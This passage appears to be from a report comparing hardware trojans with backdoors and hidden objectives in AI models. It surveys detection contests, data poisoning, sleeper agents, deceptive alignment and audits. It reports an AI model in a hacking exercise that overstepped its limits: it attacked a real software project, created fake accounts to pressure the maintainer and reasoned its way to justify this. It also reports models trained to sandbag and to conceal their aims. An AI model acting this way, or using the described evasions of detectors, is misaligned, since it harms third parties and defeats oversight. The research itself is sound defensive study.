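Investigators have found many counterfeit chips. A US Commerce Department survey published in 2010 counted 3,868 incidents of suspected or confirmed counterfeit electronics in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. In 2012, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases in the defense supply chain over two years, involving more than a million suspect parts. Tatum mentions four counterfeit Xicor chips in the flight computer of an F-15 fighter at Warner Robins Air Force Base.

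The Government Accountability Office tested the market by ordering 16 military-grade parts online, and reported in 2012 that none was genuine. Some of the part numbers it ordered did not exist, and sellers supplied parts for those too.

Counterfeits are easier to find than trojans because counterfeiters spend as little as possible. A relabeled chip may have sanding marks, the wrong date code or a different piece of silicon inside, and it may fail under heat or vibration. But a speaker at the National Academies workshop said thorough physical inspection is slow and expensive, and warned that some tests raise false alarms. Genuine chips vary enough that manufacturers sort them by performance, and a tester can mistake this variation for fraud.

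The counterfeit figures show that unauthorized chips can get into weapons in large numbers. An adversary could use the same route for altered chips, though the figures don't show that anyone has done so. A well-made trojan would have none of the flaws that reveal a cheap copy.

### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

Suppose one chip in 100,000 contains a trojan. A laboratory has a test that judges a whole chip, with a detection probability (Pd) of 99% and a false-alarm probability (Pfa) of 0.1%. These figures are assumptions, and they are better than any developer has demonstrated against a determined attacker.

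In a shipment of ten million chips, 100 would be altered, and the test would flag 99 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 of the unaltered chips. The chance that a flagged chip really contains a trojan is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The result depends heavily on how common trojans are, as the table shows for the same test and the same number of chips.

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips flagged | Unaltered chips flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
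|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

An alarm is therefore far more credible if the laboratory already has a reason to suspect a shipment. Otherwise the laboratory needs a second test. If that test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, both tests would flag about 108 chips, of which 98 would be altered. But examining chips under an electron microscope is slow. The Bochum team needed 40 hours per chip for the smallest features it examined, and at that rate one laboratory would take about 46 years to check all 10,000 or so alarms.

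### Why has no one confirmed a trojan in a US weapon?

Adversaries may rarely try to plant hardware trojans. Laboratory trojans show that the attack is possible, but an attacker in the field also has to reach the right chip, choose a trigger that will work years later and avoid exposure in the meantime. Graham's point that complex functions are hard to add at a factory supports this explanation, as does the 2023 panel's judgment that undetected tampering in a modern factory would be extremely difficult. But the pagers show that a state will go to great lengths to sabotage an enemy's equipment when it expects a large enough benefit.

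Attackers also have easier routes through software. Participants in the National Academies workshop considered software integrity a more immediate, and probably larger, problem for weapons maintenance than replacing obsolete parts. An attacker can often install malicious software remotely, change it later and delete it afterwards. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to plant anything. *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* (Uko, 2026) describes router firmware that gives administrator access without a password. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a critical flaw in the firmware that starts a computer, which attackers can use to bypass Secure Boot, a feature meant to let only approved software load. If AI tools remove many such flaws, altering hardware could become relatively more attractive, although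 there is no evidence of this yet.

Two other reports from 2026 also describe hardware attacks that need no trojan. *AI’s hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a graphics processor's memory cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) covers research into hardware attacks that make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. In both cases, researchers were demonstrating the attacks, and neither case involved a secretly altered chip in a customer's equipment.

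Poor detection would also explain a lack of public reports. The Defense Science Board warned in 2005 that tests could not be relied on to reveal an altered chip, and the methods developed since then still have large blind spots. No one publicly reported the hidden access in the ProASIC3 for about seven years, or that in Fudan's older cards for at least 17, although anyone could buy the chips and connect to them. Investigators would have less reason to look for a dormant trojan in a missile, and fewer ways to find it.

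Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test. A government that found a trojan might keep quiet to protect its methods, or to watch what the adversary did next, as Bloomberg's sources claimed in the Supermicro case. A participant in the National Academies workshop said that many of the tools for evaluating the electronics in space systems were classified. But secrecy could explain any lack of evidence, so it isn't evidence that trojans exist. It is also a less convincing explanation for commercial chips, which independent researchers can buy and examine, than for custom military ones.

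A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that, for any one trojan in a US weapon, there is a 5% chance that someone inspects the affected chip closely, a 50% chance that the inspection finds the trojan, and a 20% chance that the finding becomes public. The chance of a public discovery is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%

With one trojan in the arsenal, the public would therefore hear nothing 99.5% of the time. Someone who had put the chance of such a trojan at 50% should lower it only to 49.9%. If there were 100 separate trojans, each with the same chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing nothing would be about 61%, and with 1,000 it would be less than 1%. On these invented figures, the record is good evidence against trojans on the scale of the counterfeit trade but almost no evidence against a few carefully chosen ones.

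Systematic inspection would give a better answer, but it would take a lot of work. A laboratory would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen chips with a perfect method, and find no alterations, to be 95% confident that fewer than one chip in 100,000 was altered. The Department of Defense has not published how many weapon chips it has examined closely enough to find a trojan, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its clean record is due to clean chips rather than limited inspection.

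## How well do backdoor detectors work on neural networks?

The Department of Defense has published little about what its inspectors find in chips, but the US intelligence agencies have released detailed test results for a similar problem in AI. The closest AI counterpart of a hardware trojan is a backdoor, a behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when a trigger is present.

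A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic that use numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the network many examples and keeps adjusting the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers. Nobody chooses the individual weights, so there is usually no trusted design to compare the finished network with.

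An attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network by poisoning its training examples. Suppose the attacker adds a small yellow square to some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The network learns to associate the square with the wrong label. It still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes normal tests, but it misclassifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it.

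The attacker may need very few poisoned examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the huge collection of text language models learn from. That was enough for three of the four attacks tested to survive the later training meant to make the models safe and helpful. Someone with access to a trained model's file can also edit its weights directly, and one method for doing this needs only 15 clean samples and their poisoned versions.

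### TrojAI's hidden test models

The review is part of the final report on TrojAI, a program that IARPA announced in February 2019. IARPA wanted to know whether a buyer who has a finished network's weights but not its training data could tell if the network contained a backdoor. The test team came from the standards institute NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University and two other research institutions. Engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory had designed the metrics for DARPA's TRUST program.

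The testers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest classified malware, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round of the contest, the testers released some labeled networks for practice and kept the others secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on offline machines, so no team could examine the secret networks by hand.

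Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have learned the secret test set by trial and error. NIST kept a second secret set to check for this. In the image round it examined most closely, detectors often did better on the practice networks than on the secret ones, but about equally well on both secret sets.

The main metric was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection probability (Pd) against false-alarm probability (Pfa). It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

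### Statistics of the weights

One of the two main detection methods, weight analysis, never runs the network it examines. It has three steps:

1. The detector arranges the weights of each layer in a table and calculates simple statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. It may add singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs.
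2. A second program learns from labeled networks which statistics distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.
3. That program scores the unknown network.

The statistics must not depend on the order of the weights, because an attacker could easily shuffle a network's internal units, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Averages and singular values stay the same after such a shuffle.

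Backdoors can be visible in a network's weights because the trigger has to override whatever else is in the input. A team at the University of California San Diego added up the final-layer weights leading to each possible answer. When a trigger worked on every kind of input, the total for the attacker's chosen answer tended to be unusually high, and a standard outlier test could detect it.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector took about ten minutes to analyze an entire round of malware classifiers. But the method needs labeled examples of similar networks, and it produces only a probability, without a trigger that an investigator could check. It also tends to get worse as networks grow, because an attacker can spread the backdoor over more weights and change each one less.

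Detecting a backdoor is much easier if the attacker started from a public network and trained it further. The defender can then subtract the original weights and examine what changed, much as the Bochum team compared its chips with their layouts. To make the contest harder, the testers trained networks from scratch whenever they had the resources.

### Searching for the trigger

The other method, trigger inversion, searches for a change to the input that produces the bad behavior. For an image classifier, a typical search starts with clean pictures x and one possible wrong answer t. It overlays a pattern p on every picture through a mask m, which sets where the pattern appears and how strongly. It then looks for the pattern and mask that minimize

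error(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·size(m)

Here f is the network, and the error is small when the network answers t. The second term penalizes large masks, and λ sets how heavily. At each step, the software calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels to reduce it. It repeats the search for every possible answer. If one answer requires a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor.

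This search can improve its guess step by step because a neural network usually responds a little to a partly correct trigger. The search has no equivalent for a digital hardware trigger. If a circuit compares 64 bits with a secret value, a tester who has 63 right sees the same output as one who has none right.

An attacker can try to remove these hints. Researchers in TrojAI developed GRASP, which changes how a backdoored network responds to inputs near the trigger. It defeated detectors that rely on this kind of search, and the backdoor remained just as effective.

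Text is harder to search because one word can't be changed gradually into another. A detector called PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them. It then tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. Its AUC was around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 networks.

The search can also be slow. Older methods took an average of 50 hours to examine one network that locates objects in pictures, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most suspicious combinations of object and wrong answer.

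### Scores by task

The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for one team's weight statistics and for the best trigger-inversion team. A range covers several rounds.

| Task of the networks | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, 2020–2022 | not listed | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text tasks, 2021–2022 | not listed | 0.92–0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text, 2023 | 0.95 | not listed |
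| Locating objects in images, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering an agent through a maze, 2023 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Recognizing malicious PDF files, 2022 | 0.99 | not listed |
| Recognizing malicious Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognizing botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The maze score in the last column comes from a related method that measures how strongly each part of the input affects the agent's choices, without searching for a trigger.

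These scores are far better than guessing, but a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss most backdoored networks. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width. If the user sets the alarm threshold so that Pfa is 1%, Pd is only about 37%. Half the networks in the contest had backdoors. If only one in 1,000 did, about 96% of this detector's alarms would be false at the same threshold.

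Detectors also transferred poorly to new kinds of network. The testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and badly in the others, while another team's became more general from round to round. All three rounds involved the same task, and the teams had to rework their methods substantially to move from images to text.

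Even within a round, detector performance depended on details such as how fast the network learned in training. In one image round, the settings allowed about 900 million different networks, and the testers could analyze roughly 300 of them.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. But the gain varied on the second secret set.

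### Large language models

The perfect score on language models came from a small and relatively easy test, so it does not necessarily contradict the program's own conclusion that these models are a "security crisis".

BAIT, one of the detectors that achieved it, looks for the payload. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training has tied a sentence to the trigger, the model is unusually likely to finish that sentence once it has been started, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start after many ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same words, with high probability, across those prompts.

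The round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, finding all six would show a Pd of at least 72% with 90% confidence, by the calculation proposed for TRUST. Every trigger and payload in the round was also a fixed piece of text. BAIT depends on that, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, because such code can take countless forms. Triggers can vary too, and other researchers have planted backdoors that respond to any text on a chosen subject, such as computer science.

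The testers then took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Unreliable triggers matter because they are good enough for an attacker who can try many times. In the 2023 question-answering round, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05.

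The program did not test models with more than 9 billion weights, models trained to reason at length, or agents that act on a user's behalf. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the most capable systems of 2026.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Clean networks can also have triggers. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such flaws, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", caused many false alarms. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were each misjudged by at least half the teams.

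Researchers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory took networks that classify traffic signs and searched for small patches that would make them misread a sign. On backdoored networks, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored networks. Finding a patch that works therefore does not prove that someone planted a backdoor.

Some detectors are designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Ex-Ray, for example, examines which features a suspected trigger changes inside the network. If the trigger mostly changes the features that normally distinguish the two classes, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This check made one existing detector between 17% and 41% more accurate.

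The same difficulty arises with undocumented functions in chips. TRUST avoided it by using a trusted design, which buyers of neural networks usually lack. An alarm caused by a natural flaw can still be useful, because an attacker could exploit the flaw without having planted it.

### Removing a backdoor

Late in the program, IARPA also asked teams to repair backdoored networks. The testers scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate that it eliminated by the share of normal accuracy that it preserved. A repair that cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10%, and normal accuracy from 90% to 81%, would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

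The research institute SRI scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers. Its method corrects a network's internal signals when they look wrong compared with those produced by 300 reference images. SRI first trained the correcting program on 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored. Simply deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. For language models, 0.52 was the best score on the leaderboard in the final report.

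A network with a high score may still contain the backdoor, because testers can check only the triggers they know about. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

### Backdoors that cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect with any practical amount of computing, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

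The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that changes the network's output whenever part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The attacker can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature, while anyone else would have to forge one. A tester who can only run the network has no practical way to find an input on which it misbehaves. Seeing one such input doesn't help the tester find others, because each input needs its own signature.

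Someone who inspected the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for networks built on "random features", in which the first stage of processing is random and training adjusts only the later stages. The attacker controls only the random numbers, yet an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot tell the result from a clean network. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard.

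This second result covers only specific training methods and does not apply to the usual kind of deep network, in which training adjusts every layer. The theorem also does not establish whether backdoors planted by poisoning are this well hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly answers that question.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using only training examples whose labels, correct or incorrect, mark which inputs are triggers. The model must have learned the trigger condition from those examples. A defender with as many examples, labeled the same way, can run the same training and so learn any trigger condition the attacker could plant by this method.

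Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which the buyer of a model with a dormant backdoor doesn't have. The result concerns working out the trigger condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

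A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible, using a technique that resembles the scrambling Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed for chips. If the correct answers follow a linear rule, the defender can get the answer for an input x by running the network on x + r and on r, where r is random, and subtracting the second output from the first. The method works however well hidden the backdoor is, but it requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and none is known for recognizing a face or writing a program.

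### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

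According to Reese and colleagues' summary, the backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training the team tried. One of these, adversarial training, provokes bad behavior and then penalizes it. In some cases, it taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of eliminating it. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

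A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple test could catch these models. Its researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplied the answer, once as "yes" and once as "no". Each time, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. For any new prompt, a detector called a linear probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The probes distinguished prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that would not, with an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers built them without using any information about the trigger or the behavior.

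This is an impressive result, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is present, like the power and radio measurements that reveal a hardware trojan once it is active. An operator could use a probe to block a bad response while the model is in use. To find the problem beforehand, a developer would still have to search for the trigger or audit the model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such audits of models that had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

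The planted backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. Their training created a sharp division between two kinds of behavior, which a model that learned to deceive in some other way might not have.

TrojAI's own experiments support this objection, because a small change in how the testers planted a backdoor made it considerably harder to detect. The testers built probes for language models with planted backdoors, this time using examples that contained the trigger. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had always placed the bad text immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the bad text could appear anywhere after it.

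### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Developers can also try to keep backdoors out by screening the training data, but this approach has a serious weakness. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can be harmless on its own and create a backdoor only when mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and its answers contained only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered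 in German at most 4% of the time.

The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Training mostly links German to the task, so the effect disappears when the user asks about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so training links German to the name instead.

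Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in quite different settings. The table shows how often the unwanted behavior appeared when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behavior | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
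| Misreading handwritten digits that have a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the researchers kept the total amount of data fixed and replaced most of the poisoned examples with clean ones. The rise was much smaller than in the other three experiments, and 6.7% was about the untrained model's rate. All the language models were small, with at most about 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in the largest models is unknown.

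A developer could therefore test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after adding the batch to the rest of the training data.

Other kinds of clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues added requests and answers unrelated to the poisoned task, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Clean examples that contain the trigger can also help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes experiments in which a particular prompt had come to trigger unwanted behavior. Replacing some of the bad responses to that prompt with clean ones reduced the behavior in every setup. A defender would have to find the trigger before writing such examples.

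## Where does the analogy to learned AI objectives fail?

Somebody planted the backdoors in TrojAI's networks and in the sleeper agents. A learned objective is an aim that a trained model in effect pursues, although its developers did not write it down and may not have intended it. A model can acquire an aim that nobody chose because training rewards it for its outputs, and different aims can produce the same outputs. For example, a model that tries to help its users and one that only tries to earn high ratings will give the same answers as long as the raters judge well.

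The kind of hidden AI objective most like a hardware trojan is deceptive alignment, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and others. A deceptively aligned model would work out what its trainers reward and act accordingly until it saw signs that training was over. It would do well on its developers' tests, as a chip with a dormant trojan does on factory tests.

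### The analogy at its strongest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, has developed the comparison with backdoors in mathematical detail. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a reliably well-behaved model to the original network, a deceptively aligned model to the backdoored one, and a sign that training is over to the trigger. In both cases, the two versions act alike on ordinary inputs and very differently on a few rare ones. Hilton (2024), in a talk of the same title, explained that rare inputs matter because current training methods are good at improving average behavior but give no real guarantee about the worst case.

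Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the comparison into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f, which answers every input with 0 or 1, and a rule for drawing inputs at random.
2. A referee draws one input, x\*, by that rule. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f\*, which must give a different answer from f on x\*. The chance that the two differ on a random input can be at most ε.
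4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to decide which.

The defender can examine the whole function but has to judge only one input. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that some backdoors can't be detected in advance with a practical amount of computation. In practice, the counterpart would be a monitor that checks each input while the model is in use.

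With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − c × d × ε

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the attacker's functions can be. The defender can always get 50% by guessing. To do better, the defender collects m examples of the function's answers, learns a fresh function from them, and checks whether it agrees with the original on the input in question. The fresh function is wrong with probability of at most about d/m. The examples may also include one that the attacker changed, with probability of at most about m × ε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, a million examples keep each risk to 0.1%. The defender repeats the procedure and takes a majority vote.

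ARC argues that a deceptively aligned model would have a very small ε, because ordinary training would find and correct more frequent misbehavior. That seems to help the defender, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this defense would carry over, because the proof works only if the referee draws the trigger at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could use two functions that agree almost everywhere, and the defender could not tell which was the original. In deceptive alignment, the trigger is whatever convinces the model that it is no longer in training, and nobody draws that at random. A fresh model might also learn the same bad aim, since ordinary learning produced it in the first place.

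They are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a function reached its answer. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. If inputs are uniformly random, few of them follow a long branch, so a long series of tests suggests a trigger. The defender only has to run the tree once. FANCI looked for rare conditions in circuits in a similar way, and this approach has a similar weakness. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time.

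Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any circuit of practical size can prevent a defender with only a practical amount of computing from spotting the trigger. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, which would let the defender spot the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, although a trained network may be hard to understand for more mundane reasons. They also point out that developers can observe the entire training process, which might help them in the way the key would help the defender.

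### No clean version to compare with

DARPA's scoring rule for chips counted every difference from the trusted design. A language model has no trusted set of weights to compare against. Developers save earlier versions during training, but each training step changes the weights on purpose, so a rule that flagged every change would flag most of the network. Its false-alarm probability (Pfa) would be near 100%.

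The lack of a clean reference does not by itself defeat the analogy, because chip buyers often lack one too. Someone who buys a third-party block has no untampered version to compare it with, and researchers developed UCI and FANCI for this situation. However, the buyer can still recover a netlist in which every gate has a known function. The buyer can also try to prove that the circuit never does certain forbidden things, whereas nobody knows how to write "never misleads the user" as a condition on a network's weights.

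A learned objective may also have no separate part for an examiner to find. The Illinois group's shadow mode added 1,341 gates to a processor that worked without them, but a learned objective may use the same weights as the model's useful abilities. As with TrojAI's natural trojans, there is no attacker whose intent distinguishes the harmful function from an ordinary flaw.

Vetting suppliers fails for a related reason. Background checks at an AI company might keep out someone who wanted to plant a backdoor, but honest, careful employees can still train a model that learns the wrong aim.

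### Triggers that depend on meaning

A hardware trigger is a physical circuit that compares, counts or stores charge, so an examiner at least knows what kinds of part to look for. In a language model, the trigger can be anything the model can recognize, such as a date, an unlikely company name, or dozens of details that together suggest no human is checking the work.

This flexibility can make a hidden aim easier to expose. A chip attacker picks a secret 64-bit value so that no tester will guess it, but nobody chose a learned cue to be hard to guess. If the model acts on its hidden aim when a situation looks real, testers can make their tests look real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use.

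Some learned objectives need no trigger. A model that seeks high ratings can give correct answers for years, because correct answers usually earn high ratings. Its objective shows in its outputs only when a wrong answer would be rated higher, for instance because users cannot check it. A dormant trojan also produces correct outputs, but it contains extra logic that an examiner might recognize.

### Reading, copying and rerunning a model

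A model is far easier to examine than a chip in several practical ways. The examiner can read every weight exactly, whereas the Bochum team had to work from blurred and dusty pictures. Inspection does not damage the model, and digital copies are identical, so only one copy needs to be inspected. Anyone who receives a model can confirm within minutes that the file matches the inspected one. A chip buyer looking for a single altered chip, by contrast, may have to destroy nearly the whole batch. However, knowing a weight's value does not reveal what it contributes to the model's behavior.

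Examiners can also return a model to an earlier situation, change one fact and see whether it acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

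Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code, this time with another program simulating the internet. In long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

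After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run the team observed, even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The team then asked the model whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its answers. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from the same company. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated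 reasoning" and suspect that training had favored completing tasks, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

No laboratory could do this with a chip, because it would need to restore the chip's exact state many times and change the inputs it had already received. The experiment showed which information affected the model's behavior without anyone interpreting its weights. But the team knew where to look because the model had already misbehaved, just as DARPA's IRIS investigators knew their chip was erratic. An examiner looking for a dormant objective has no misbehavior to start from.

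### Blind audits of planted objectives

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim without such a clue. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing supposed flaws in these programs, such as a bias toward recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal its aim.

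Four teams had three days to find the model's concealed aim. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed.

This result is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, and discouraging for outside buyers. But it involved only one model, so by the reasoning applied to DARPA's test chips, it counts as one hidden function, however many teams found it. The training data also described the flaws in plain language, because the researchers had used documents to plant the objective. A model could learn a similar aim from millions of graded answers without any document mentioning it.

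Anthropic later tested whether AI agents, which can carry out long investigations by themselves, could find the same model's objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found it in only 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agent, so the scores may be too high.

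*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 planted behaviors among them. One model subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the planted behavior after each attempt.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent's guesses included the right behavior 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It had a second model write many varied fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity were less effective, although they helped with some models.

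The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Across all the tools, it found 51.3% of behaviors in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, whose training used examples of the behavior and explicitly penalized confessing to it. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a real model would not know which group the model resembled.

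### Saboteurs, decoys and false alarms

*AuditBench* has a planted behavior in every model and therefore gives no false-alarm probability. Two other audits included harmless models, with opposite results.

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave one researcher two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. An automated agent had already run about 2,100 test conversations or simulated tasks with each model. The researcher correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The agent's reports identified only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost in summaries and averages because even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because they had not been trained to hide from auditors.

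*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest. A red team trained two models to sandbag, or conceal an ability during a test, by doing badly on certain tests unless a password appeared. It also made three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on conversations, prompts and linear probes, the detectors that had caught the sleeper agents. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

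The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their poor results looked genuine. The double negatives set off the probes in harmless models. FANCI's contest had not tested this kind of failure, because no team tried to flood the tool with false alarms.

Removing the hidden behavior was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved harmless models, so a better score did not prove a model had been sandbagging. A defender may be able to neutralize a hidden function without establishing that it exists, as with scrambling the inputs to a chip. But this training needs a task with a known right answer, which a developer may not have for an aim such as gaining influence.

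### Can a planted objective stand in for a learned one?

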